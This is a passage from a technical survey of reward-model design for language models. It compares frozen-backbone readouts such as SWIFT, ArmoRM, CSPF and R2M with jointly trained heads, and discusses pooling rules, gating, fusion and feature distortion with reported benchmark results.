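SWIFT was trained on the same kinds of questions it was tested on, while the public reward models had mostly been trained on other data. Several had been trained on MATH and GSM8K, but not on answers from these three models in this format. This mismatch had an especially large effect on AQuA-RAT. A single answer from Ministral was correct 56.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 27.2% when EurusRM-7B chose among 64 answers. Fine-tuning EurusRM-7B on this dataset raised its accuracy to 71.0%, compared with 78.0% for SWIFT.

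The answer format may explain much of that jump. Under the instructions, the model had to put a single letter in a box, and any other format would count as incorrect. A reward model that scores a clear explanation above a correctly boxed letter will choose many answers that the test marks as wrong. A readout trained on the test's own labels can learn the format quickly. Some of SWIFT's lead over the public models may therefore come from learning how these datasets mark answers rather than from judging the soundness of the reasoning better.

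The fine-tuned EurusRM-7B is the more informative comparison because it could also learn the format, but it was only lightly trained. Guo and colleagues used LoRA at rank 4 because of limited resources, and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer per question, while SWIFT could learn from all eight answers. Fine-tuning raised EurusRM-7B's score on MATH only from 51.0% to 51.1%. The model also differs from SWIFT in its backbone, pooling and loss. The results therefore show that a small readout can beat a lightly fine-tuned reward model on the kind of data both were trained on, but not that freezing the backbone is better than training it. A direct test would fine-tune the model that writes the answers together with the same gated readout, which none of the baselines does.

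The labels also matter. Whether an answer to a maths problem is correct is closely related to how confident the model was while solving it, and earlier work had found that hidden states encode this confidence. Human preferences also depend on tone, honesty and usefulness, which a model may represent less clearly. The loss function seems to matter less. When Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on MATH, it averaged 57.0% with a pairwise Bradley-Terry loss and 57.5% with the standard loss. The pairs still came from correctness labels, so this result doesn't show how well SWIFT would learn human preferences. A later section covers experiments with GRM that compare frozen and fine-tuned backbones on preference data.

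The answering model's hidden states depend only on the text and the model's weights, so anyone with the weights can recompute them by running the model over the finished answer. SWIFT benefits because it gets these states without an extra run of the model, and because they come from the model whose mistakes it has to detect. However, each model needs its own SWIFT readout, and a readout may miss errors that the model itself represents as correct.

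A reward model with a different backbone may catch some of those. Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT with public reward models, either by averaging their rescaled scores or by ranking the answers under each model and choosing the one whose worse rank was best. This improved accuracy further on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but brought no significant gain on MATH. The improvements suggest that the two kinds of model make different errors.

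### What the gates and layers contribute

Without the gates, SWIFT's average on MATH fell from 57.5% to 54.8%. The score fell for all three models at all three values of N, by 1.2 to 5.0 points. This comparison isolates the effect of the pooling rule unusually well because both versions use identical hidden states. The version without gates still beat the best public reward model by 1.9 points, so the gates account for 2.7 points of SWIFT's 4.6-point lead. The ablation has no last-token version, so we can't tell whether SWIFT needs the other tokens at all.

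Guo and colleagues also show nine scored answers and mark the tokens with the largest and smallest products of gate and score. Many are numbers, the words "answer" and "boxed", or the marker that ends the model's turn. In one wrong solution from Llama-3.1-8B, the end marker had a product of −18.63, the largest contribution of any token. The weights in these examples often favour the end of the response, so SWIFT may have learned something between mean and last-token pooling.

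Another possible explanation for the attention to the end marker is that it helps detect unfinished answers. The software limited each training answer to 1,024 new tokens. An answer cut off at that point usually lacks both a final result and the end marker, and the test counts it as wrong. Detecting such answers is useful for best-of-N, but it is much easier than finding a mistake in a completed solution.

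SWIFT doesn't need every layer. Using only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 74.5% across the three maths datasets, compared with 74.6% using all layers. This smaller version, which has about 33,000 parameters, was 2.6 points worse on MATH with 64 answers but 1.4 points better on GSM8K. Differences of this size on 500 questions can easily arise by chance.

An experiment meant for closed models suggests that SWIFT would do worse with the final layer alone. Some companies don't release hidden states but do reveal logits, the numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. SWIFT trained on logits averaged 52.8% on MATH, 4.7 points below the full version. Logits are a linear function of the rescaled final hidden state, so a linear readout of them can't use information found only in earlier layers. Part of the gap may instead come from the difficulty of training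 a readout on a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. But it makes sense that a frozen model's final layer isn't the best source for a judgement, since pretraining has shaped it to predict the next token.

### Pooling features that nobody trained for judging

The choice of pooling rule should matter more when the backbone is frozen, because the backbone can't adapt to the rule. Several studies have compared rules on frozen models, with conflicting results.

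Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) favour the mean in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B image captions, asked it to imagine each scene and collected the final-layer states of the 128 tokens it generated. Without training a readout, they measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that a vision model also represented as similar. The mean over the generated tokens agreed with the vision model better than any single token, attention pooling or max pooling did. For the prompt's tokens, the mean was only about as good as the best single tokens near the end. The agreement score was 0.410 for the mean of the generated tokens and 0.184 for the mean of the prompt's tokens.

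This measures whether a vector captures what a text is about. A reward model has to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and those answers are about the same thing. Wang and colleagues found a similar benefit from combining parts of the generated text on mathematics and science questions, where they compared the hidden states with embeddings of the official solutions. But they measured similarity between problems and did not test which of two answers to one problem was better.

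Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, also found the mean better, and their task is closer to judging. Their method, SOAP, takes a record of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and looks for the step that caused the failure. A frozen language model reads the record, and SOAP pools the hidden states of each step into one vector v. A singular value decomposition of many such vectors, which needs no labels for individual steps, finds the main directions in which they vary. SOAP uses a selected group of these directions and gives each step the score

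S = 1 / (q + ε),

where q is the average squared projection of v onto the selected directions and ε is a tiny constant. Most steps in the reference data are ordinary, and the decisive errors tend to project less strongly onto these directions, so their scores are higher. A further stage uses attention weights to pass blame from later steps back to earlier ones.

Before that further stage, SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B found the right step in 39.15% of runs from one benchmark when it averaged the tokens, and in 29.10% when it used each step's last token. Across two language models and four sets of runs, averaging did better in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. The test sets for that benchmark had only 63 runs each, so the gap is about six runs per set, but it is consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

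However, the comparison favours the mean, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labeled validation runs to choose the layer and the group of directions for mean pooling, then kept these settings for the last token. The best settings for the last token could be different. Their own explanation for the result is that the last token's state mostly reflects what comes next.

Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for safety in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. They built a reward model on the frozen hidden states of Llama2-7B. A linear classifier for each layer scores the last token's hidden state, and a softmax gate sets the weight of each layer's score in the total, whereas SWIFT's gates weight tokens. They trained the reward model on pairs of safer and less safe responses, using a Bradley-Terry-style loss that also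 requires a margin between the two scores.

The reward model then selected the safest of several responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones. Two other models judged the selected responses. Each cell gives the percentage that they found unsafe, with Llama Guard 2 before the slash and MD-Judge after it, so lower is better:

| Test prompts | No selection | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
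| Anthropic red-team prompts | 32.5 / 56.6 | 18.7 / 35.7 | 31.6 / 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 31.9 / 22.2 | 22.1 / 13.4 | 21.5 / 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | 35.2 / 68.3 | 17.7 / 43.4 | 43.4 / 77.3 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | 16.4 / 65.9 | 9.5 / 42.3 | 13.2 / 53.5 |

The mean was worse in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information, but that can't be the whole explanation. If irrelevant information had only hidden the signal, selection would have become random and the results would have stayed near those without selection. On Salad-Bench they were 8 to 9 points worse than without selection, so the reward model must have tended to score unsafe responses higher when it used averaged vectors. It had probably learned a pattern that separated safe from unsafe responses in its training data but was reversed on these prompts.

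Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well linear readouts on three frozen models separated true from false answers to questions, and positive from negative reviews. The last token worked better than max pooling on both tasks for all three models. Max pooling also did poorly in fine-tuned reward models.

Their main experiment concerns how to fit the readout once the pooling rule is fixed. The simplest direction is Δμ, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. A better one also takes account of how much the states vary within each class:

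w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how strong the correction is. At a suitable λ, a randomly chosen positive example scored higher than a randomly chosen negative one 96% to 98% of the time. With the plain difference Δμ, this fell to between 60% and 89%. The hidden states, the layer and the token were the same in both cases. A poor result from a frozen representation may therefore be due to a badly fitted readout, even when the pooling rule is a good one.

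### Why the studies disagree

All of these comparisons used frozen backbones, so freezing can't explain the disagreement. Differences in what the studies predicted explain part of it. A text's topic appears in many tokens, which suits averaging and fits Wang and colleagues' result. But harmfulness also usually affects much of a response, and the mean did badly on it. SOAP looks for a single faulty step, but it first averages within that step, which avoids diluting the error over the whole record.

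The position of the last token may matter as much. Wang and colleagues cut the text off after 128 tokens, which will often be in the middle of a sentence. In SOAP, the last token of a step comes just before the next step begins. Deng and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker, read the last token of a complete response or review, where the hidden state is more likely to reflect the whole text. These differences in position would account for all four results, but none of the studies varied the position while keeping the task the same. They also don't explain Ennadir and colleagues' experiments, in which the mean was far better than the last token at classifying complete questions about banking.

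The results are also hard to compare because the readouts were trained differently. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on one dataset and tested it on others, while Ennadir and colleagues trained theirs for the tasks on which they tested it. A readout of averaged vectors might do well on data like its training data but poorly on other datasets.

The evidence therefore doesn't generally favor either the mean or the last token on frozen models. The choice matters less with learned gates, because equal gates give the mean and gates closed everywhere except at the end give the last token. So SWIFT's design is a reasonable default when there are enough labels to train the gates. With few labels, or with test data unlike the training data, it would be safer to compare the two simple rules on held-out examples from the intended use.

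### Where frozen features fall short

SWIFT can combine information from different layers, but it can't make an early layer compute something new and pass the result to later ones. *Streaming Looking Ahead* (2025) tested a design that can do this, with a separate reward channel running through all of the model's layers. It worked better than small heads on top of the model. This suggests that some of the information needed for judging has to be computed inside the network, though the channel also has more trainable parameters than the heads.

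Freezing also becomes difficult when developers use the reward to train the model that supplies the hidden states. Each update changes the hidden states, so a readout trained on the old ones can become less accurate. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model using their reward model, they updated the readout after every batch to keep it accurate. The readout is small, so this takes little compute, but the backbone is no longer frozen and the two parts have to keep adjusting to each other.

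Clear differences between hidden states don't guarantee good selection. Deng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses and found the two groups more distinct in Llama2-13B than in the 7B model. But selecting responses with these states reduced the average share of unsafe ones from only 38.4% to 36.3% for the 13B model, and from 41.1% to 25.1% for the 7B model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem with a more direct measure, accuracy on preference pairs. Higher accuracy did not ensure better selection among candidate responses.

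## Training the parts one after another: ArmoRM

SWIFT reads its scores from a language model that was not trained to judge responses. ArmoRM also trains its readout on a frozen backbone, but that backbone comes from an existing reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. To let people see why a response gets its score, ArmoRM rates each response on 19 named qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and combines these ratings with weights that depend on the prompt.

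The weights apply to qualities, not to tokens. All 19 scores come from the last token's hidden state, so the pooling is ordinary last-token pooling. ArmoRM still bears on joint training, because its backbone, its quality scores and its weights were the work of three separate training steps:

| Step | Trained | Frozen | Labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backbone and a linear head | – | Preference pairs | Bradley-Terry |
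| 2 | 19 linear quality scores | Backbone | Ratings | Squared error |
| 3 | Gate and one scale factor | Backbone and quality scores | Preference pairs | Bradley-Terry |

### From hidden state to quality scores

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM from a reward model that others had already trained. In a blog post, they identify it as FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They kept its backbone and replaced its head.

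The new layer computes one score per quality,

rᵢ = wᵢ·h_T + bᵢ,

where h_T is the last token's final-layer hidden state. Training minimises the squared difference between each score and the rating that an annotator gave. The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, which Wang and colleagues convert to a range from 0 to 1. They keep similar qualities apart if different judges rated them. For example, there are two helpfulness scores, one learned from human annotators and one from GPT-4.

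No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. The paper's formula minimises the loss over the backbone's weights as well, but the backbone stayed frozen in the experiments. The 19 scores therefore share no trainable parameters. Fitting them amounts to 19 separate linear regressions, so a dataset that rates only safety can't affect the coherence score.

Most of the scores tend to rise with verbosity. A weighted average with positive weights would inherit this bias, so the next operation subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

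r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity.

Wang and colleagues choose λᵢ so that r′ᵢ has no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback. This removes the relationship only on average and on one dataset, so it may remain on other kinds of text. The correction also penalises responses that are long for good reason.

### A gate that reads the prompt

The gate is a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6.3 million parameters. Its input is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which the backbone computes anyway while processing the response. A softmax turns its outputs into 19 weights gᵢ, and the final score is

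R = g₁r′₁ + … + g₁₉r′₁₉.

Suppose there are only two qualities besides verbosity, with λ = 0.5 for helpfulness and λ = 0 for safety. Response A is helpful but long and somewhat unsafe, while response B is safer and shorter:

| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

For a prompt about algebra, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1. A then scores 0.445 and B 0.405. For a prompt about mixing household chemicals, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8. Two responses to that prompt with the same quality scores as A and B would get 0.41 and 0.79, so the ranking would reverse. The length correction cuts A's lead in helpfulness from 0.30 to 0.10, so A wins only if helpfulness gets more than five sixths of the weight.

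These differences are small for the Bradley-Terry loss. A lead of 0.04 would give a 51% probability that A is preferred. Wang and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a learned factor β, which starts at 100. At that starting value, the same lead gives 98%.

Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so they also share the gate's weights. Substituting the formula for rᵢ gives a score of u(x)·h_T plus a constant for the prompt, where

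u(x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)(wᵢ − λᵢ w_verbosity).

ArmoRM is thus a last-token reward model with a linear head whose direction changes with the prompt, so the prompt can change the ranking of responses through the head as well as the backbone.

### What the gate adds

In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues compare the gate with 19 learned weights that stay the same for every prompt. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent. The first row is the model that supplied the backbone, with its original head.

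| Readout | Overall | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Quality scores, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| Quality scores, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

All three readouts use the same hidden states. The first two are also the same kind of function, because fixed weights make u a single vector. The 1.3-point difference between them must therefore come from how that vector was trained, including the data used. Letting the vector depend on the prompt adds another 4.1 points. About three quarters of this gain comes from harder chat, which rises by 14.5 points, far more than chance would explain on 456 pairs.

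ArmoRM scored 89.0%, close to the 89.3% of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. The frozen hidden states evidently held much more useful information than their original head extracted.

The comparison does not show whether the named qualities are needed. The gate has millions of parameters, while there are only 19 fixed weights, and Wang and colleagues did not test a nonlinear head of similar size to the gate that maps the hidden state directly to a score. They also did not train the gate and the backbone together.

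### The case for training in sequence

Training the parts separately lets each one learn from the labels that suit it. The regression learns from ratings, which show how far apart two responses are. In UltraFeedback, a pair of responses rated 5 and 1 would get the same preference label as a pair rated 3 and 2. The gate learns from about a million preference pairs, many of which have no ratings for separate qualities. Joint training could also use both kinds of label by adding the two losses, but developers would then have to choose how to weight them.

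A second advantage is that the quality scores keep their meaning. If the Bradley-Terry loss could change wᵢ, the honesty score might come to measure whatever best predicts preferences, such as a confident tone. Freezing wᵢ prevents this, and other researchers can use the scores without the gate. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's 19 scores to simulate different preferences when training a language model. It then evaluates the model on five of the scores, three of which it did not use in training.

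Even when the scores are meaningful, the weights may not be. The blog post by Wang and colleagues shows the weights for a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". After the length correction, the largest in magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. The gate learned only to predict preferences, and a score trained on code may happen to correlate with something useful in other text. The weights therefore don't show that the model judges a list of synonyms mainly as code.

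Training in sequence also takes little compute. Using stored hidden states, Wang and colleagues fitted the quality scores on a CPU and the gate on a single GPU. Training the gate requires three vectors per preference pair: one for the prompt and one for each response. At 16-bit precision, the vectors for a million pairs take up about 25 gigabytes. The same space would hold SWIFT's joined vectors for fewer than 200 responses of 500 tokens.

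A further argument, which the next section takes up, is that an untrained head can damage good features if both start training at once.

### What the later steps can't repair

The only information the gate receives about a response is its 19 scores. If the hidden states of two responses differ only along a direction that doesn't affect any of these scores, the responses get the same final score whatever the weights. If the safety score doesn't reflect a dangerous instruction in the response, the gate can change the weight on safety but can't correct the score.

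Joint training would send a correction back to the backbone. If Δ is the preferred response's lead, the gradient of the loss with respect to its hidden state is

−β(1 − σ(βΔ)) u(x).

Training would therefore move this hidden state in the direction u(x) and the rejected response's hidden state in the opposite direction. ArmoRM's third step discards this signal. How much this hurts performance depends on what the backbone learned in the first step, and Wang and colleagues did not repeat their experiment with a backbone that had never been trained to judge responses.

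### Fusing frozen reward models

One way to work around missing information is to add other frozen models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *CSPF*, short for Constrained Shared-Private Fusion. Their main version combines ArmoRM with two other reward models of about 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2 and OffsetBias. It works as follows:

1. From a layer three quarters of the way through each backbone, CSPF takes the last token's hidden state and the mean over the response, and joins them end to end.
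2. A learned projection for each model brings these vectors to a common size.
3. One encoder, shared by all three models, extracts what they have in common. A private encoder for each model extracts the rest.
4. A fusion module combines the six resulting vectors, and a head computes the reward from them and the three models' own scores.

Training updates only the parts after the frozen backbones, mainly through the Bradley-Terry loss. Two small additional loss terms align the shared vectors across models and make each model's private vectors similar to one another.

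Zhang and colleagues trained on votes from LM-Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. They used another collection of human preferences, PPE, as an out-of-distribution test. Their baselines include a frozen Skywork model with a new prediction head, called an adapter, and the same model fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 16. The figures are accuracies in percent, with PPE averaged over six categories:

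| Reward model | LM-Arena | PPE | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, unchanged | 54.6 | 55.1 | – |
| Skywork, unchanged | 60.4 | 60.2 | – |
| Average of the three models' scores | 56.5 | 58.9 | – |
| Skywork with LoRA | 66.3 | 59.8 | 1 |
| Frozen Skywork with adapter | 66.8 | 61.2 | 6 |
| CSPF | 68.0 | 61.7 | 3 |

Comparing the adapter and LoRA rows is the closest test of freezing here. Both start from the same model and train for one epoch on the same data with the same loss, and the adapter, which keeps the model frozen, scores 0.6 and 1.4 points higher. But the LoRA model uses its original head, while the adapter reads an intermediate layer, includes the mean over the response and receives the original score. These differences could explain the gap on PPE. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the layer in CSPF, moving the last-token readout from the final layer to three quarters of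 the depth, PPE accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.0%. Adding the mean over the response raised it to 61.4%.

LoRA's small drop on PPE, from 60.2% to 59.8%, is also hard to interpret because it comes from a single run. A simpler version of CSPF had a standard deviation of 0.66 points across three seeds. LoRA might also do better with another learning rate or a richer readout. The result therefore supports trying a frozen adapter first, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning the backbone is worse.

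The adapter on Skywork alone provides 6.4 of the 7.6 points that CSPF gains on LM-Arena, so most of the gain doesn't need several models. CSPF also trained for three epochs, while the adapter trained for one. The separate shared and private encoders raised PPE accuracy by 0.4 points over feeding the projected vectors directly into a fusion head, which is less than that version's variation between seeds. The two extra loss terms added about 0.1 points. Adding more reward models to the three made the results worse.

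CSPF's lead of more than 11 points over averaged scores on LM-Arena is weaker evidence about hidden states than it seems, because the averaging method used the votes only to learn how to rescale the scores. A fairer comparison would be with a gate like ArmoRM's, trained on LM-Arena to weight the three models' scores according to the prompt, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

### Updating the readout during reinforcement learning

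The order of training matters for a different reason once a reward model is in use, because reinforcement learning changes the language model's responses and a frozen reward model may score the new ones inaccurately. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that keeps the reward model's backbone frozen but updates its readout at every training step.

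The ArmoRM paper gives two reasons for keeping the backbone frozen. The first is that retraining all of it at every step would take too much computation. The second is that the backbone is more reliable than the head, because it learned general representations from a vast amount of text, while the head learned only from preference data.

R2M also uses attention to pool token representations from another model, the language model in training, as a new input to the readout. The attention layer takes its query from the reward model's last-token state and its keys and values from the language model's hidden states. R2M mixes the pooled vector with the original last-token state and passes the result to the head. The original state starts with all the weight, and its share falls gradually to a minimum of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the experiment.

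The updates need no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M takes the responses that currently score highest and lowest, treats them as a preference pair and applies the Bradley-Terry loss. A second term spreads out the scores within each group, because the responses grow more alike as training continues.

The table gives results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. All values are percentages. The first two columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the third is the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

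| Reward model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Summaries (Pythia-2.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4 | 21.9 | 75.3 |
| Whole model trained further beforehand | 30.5 | 22.8 | 67.3 |
| Only the head updated at each step | 31.0 | 23.2 | 66.9 |
| R2M without updates | 24.4 | 15.8 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 34.5 | 24.8 | 81.6 |

Updating the head alone helped a little in dialogue but lowered the win rate for summaries by 8.4 points. Huang and colleagues attribute its limited benefit to the labels, which come from the reward model's own scores. If the model ranks two responses wrongly, the update makes it more confident in that ranking.

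R2M uses its own scores as labels too, so its better results probably depend on the extra hidden states. Replacing them with random noise lowered the Llama result from 34.5% to 25.4%. The row without updates shows that the readout also had to learn to use them. After training, R2M's accuracy on 1,024 UltraFeedback test pairs was 77.4% with Qwen and 78.6% with Llama, compared with 72.3% for the original reward model.

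These results support updating a readout while the backbone stays frozen, provided the readout receives new information. They don't show that freezing the backbone gives better rewards. Huang and colleagues compared the memory and time needed for full and partial updates, but their baselines don't include a version of R2M that also updates the backbone.

### No direct comparison of the two orders

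None of these papers compares joint and sequential training of the same complete reward model. *HPSv3++* (2026), on a reward model for generated images, comes close to that comparison for one component. It first trains the whole model, then freezes the vision encoder and language model and trains the reward head and a new module that estimates how capable the image generator was. Accuracy on its main benchmark rose from 76.5% to 86.7% in the second stage, but that stage also added unlabeled images and new inputs.

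With the new module pretrained and then frozen, accuracy was 77.8%. Training the pretrained module further along with the head gave 81.8%, and training it from random weights gave 86.7%. Freezing a part that had learned a different task clearly hurt accuracy here. The large encoders stayed frozen in all three versions, so the result doesn't settle whether they should have been trained further too.

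ArmoRM would suit a full test because its data and losses are already separate. Researchers could add the regression loss to the Bradley-Terry loss, jointly train the backbone, quality scores and gate on the same data, and compare the result with the three-step version. They would need to measure accuracy on new preference pairs and check the 19 scores against new ratings, since joint training might improve the ranking while making the honesty score a worse measure of honesty.

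## Training the backbone and the head together: GRM

Unlike ArmoRM's later steps, joint training updates the backbone using gradients that pass through the head. Developers usually initialize the head randomly, so the backbone's first updates depend on a head that has not yet learned anything about quality.

### What one update changes

Let z⁺ and z⁻ be the pooled vectors of the preferred and the rejected response, and let w be the weights of a linear head. The model gives the annotator's choice the probability p = σ(w·z⁺ − w·z⁻), and the loss is −log p. Its gradients are

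∂L/∂z⁺ = −(1 − p)w, ∂L/∂z⁻ = (1 − p)w, ∂L/∂w = −(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻).

Gradient descent pushes the preferred response's vector by (1 − p)w and the rejected response's vector by −(1 − p)w, both scaled by the learning rate. It also turns w towards the preferred vector minus the rejected one. The two vectors are not parameters, so training moves them by updating the backbone's weights, and they follow these pushes only approximately.

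With a small random head, p is close to 0.5 and the push is about half of w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so hardly any of the first push follows the direction that already separated good answers from bad ones. The loss still falls, because moving preferred responses along w raises their scores whatever w is. Meanwhile, the head turns towards the differences that the backbone already encoded. The finished model depends on how fast the backbone and the head each change.

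### How pooling distributes the push

The pooling rule determines how the push on z⁺ reaches the individual tokens. Leaving out the common factor (1 − p), token t's vector receives:

- Last-token pooling: w if t is the last token, and nothing otherwise.
- Mean pooling: w/T.
- Max pooling: those coordinates of w in which token t has the largest value.
- Attention pooling: aₜw + aₜ(sₜ − R)u.

In the last formula, aₜ is the token's attention weight, sₜ = w·hₜ is its score, R is the score of the whole response, and u is the learned vector that sets the weights. The first term changes the token's score and the second changes its weight. If a token scores above the response's average, giving it more weight raises the response's score, so the second term moves its vector along u. Under all four rules, the gradients of R with respect to the token vectors add up to w.

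The four-token response from the first section shows the difference. The head was (1, −1), the token scores were 1, −2, 1 and 1, and the second token was the wrong word. The vector u = (−0.65, 0.65) produces the attention weights used there, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. If annotators rejected this response, its tokens receive these pushes, again without the factor (1 − p):

| Pooling | Token 1 | Wrong word | Token 3 | Last token |
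|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | −w |
| Mean | −0.25w | −0.25w | −0.25w | −0.25w |
| Attention | +0.04w | −1.11w | +0.04w | +0.04w |

Attention pooling concentrates the correction on the wrong word. It pushes the harmless tokens slightly the other way, because in this example a higher score for them comes with a lower weight, and the lower weight has the larger effect.

Training also updates the vector u. A preferred response moves u in the direction of (1 − p) Σₜ aₜ(sₜ − R)hₜ, which shifts weight towards tokens that score above the response's average. For a rejected response, the sign reverses. While the head is still random, the token scores are random too, so attention pooling initially learns its weights from noise.

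Mean pooling sends a small gradient to each token's representation, and these gradients all update the same backbone weights. They add up for features the tokens share and largely cancel for features specific to each token. Joint training with mean pooling should therefore change how the backbone represents broad properties of a text more easily than how it represents a single word.

Developers can't choose the pooling rule and the representation independently when they train them together, because the pooling rule determines which hidden states the loss changes directly. A different rule applied afterwards would use vectors adapted to the original one. This is consistent with the last-token model's failure when Qiu and colleagues applied its head to earlier sentences. With frozen features, as in SWIFT, training changes only the readout, so developers can try several pooling rules on the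 same vectors.

### Pairs whose vectors are nearly the same

The gradient for the head has length (1 − p)‖z⁺ − z⁻‖, so the size of an update depends on both how wrong the model is and how far apart the two vectors are. For the two responses about Schrödinger's cat, p is almost exactly 0.5, so 1 − p is large enough for a substantial correction, but if the backbone gives both responses nearly the same vector, the head hardly changes.

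Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, argue that the backbone's update has the same weakness. For their bound, they assume that when two responses have similar vectors, changing the backbone's weights also affects both vectors similarly. This may not hold for every pair, so they also measured gradients. Among pairs with nearly the same score difference, the gradient grew with the distance between the vectors. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

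Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖z⁺ − z⁻‖, where μ is a running average of the distances between the two answers' vectors. If the average is 10, a pair at distance 2 counts five times as much as it otherwise would. They report gains of over 5% on RewardBench's reasoning section. The method would also give more weight to pairs whose vectors are close because the answers are equally good, and the labels on those pairs may be little more than chance.

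Pooling affects this distance. If two 400-token responses first differ at token 390, causal attention makes their first 389 hidden states identical. Their means can then differ only through the last 11 vectors, each weighted 1/400, while the last token's vector can reflect the whole difference.

The Bradley-Terry loss also never reaches zero. A score is the product of the length of w, the length of z and the cosine of the angle between them, so once a model ranks its training pairs correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the vectors longer. This increases the scale of the scores without improving any ranking.

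A common penalty for a related problem adds λ(r⁺ + r⁻)² to the loss, which pushes both vectors the same way along w until the two scores are centred on zero. Scores of 5 and 3 incur a penalty, but scores of 1 and −1 or 100 and −100 don't, so the penalty fixes the zero point without stopping the vectors from growing. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on a reward model for images and text, reports trying λ up to 0.1 and leaving the penalty out of the final recipe.

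### How a random head can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a new head and a pretrained network start training together. It proves its main result for a linear network and tests it on image classifiers.

An example with two inputs shows the mechanism. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature f = x₁ + x₂, the correct output is 2f, and the head multiplies f by a number v. The training data contain only the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, whose correct output is 2. If the feature stays frozen, training sets v to 2, and the model also gives the correct output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, which is not in the training data.

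If v starts at zero and both parts train together in small steps, the head grows to about 1.25 and the feature becomes 1.6x₁ + x₂. The output for the training input is the correct 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but the output for the unseen input is 1.25 instead of 2. Training increased the feature's weight only on x₁, the direction that the data covered, and the head adapted to that larger weight.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that when the pretrained features are perfect, fine-tuning a linear model with a randomly initialised head causes error outside the range of its training data, while training only the head does not. The error is present at every point of fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

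Their remedy is to train the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tune both together. In the example, v would already be 2 when the second stage began, so the error would be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. Real features are imperfect, so they would still change, but the updates would come through a head that had already learned something about the task. ArmoRM stops after the first stage.

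They tested the three procedures on image datasets, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Training | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Everything at once | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The first column averages six datasets and the second ten. The shifts include training on sketches and testing on photographs or paintings, and training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Full fine-tuning did worse than training the head alone on eight of the ten shifted sets, and the other two were built to resemble the training data closely. Using the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate narrowed the gap, but full fine-tuning still scored 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone.

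The measurements only partly support the explanation. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar images move more. But in the linear model, the features of inputs unlike the training data don't move at all, and here they moved almost as much as those of familiar images. Training the head first made both movements about 20 times smaller, which is stronger evidence that a poor initial head causes most of the change.

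Whether this carries over to reward models depends on how well the pretrained features suit judging responses. The image networks had learned features that distinguished objects well. With a weaker version of the same pretraining, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning could do better on shifted images too. A language model's hidden states may need to change much more before they suit judging.

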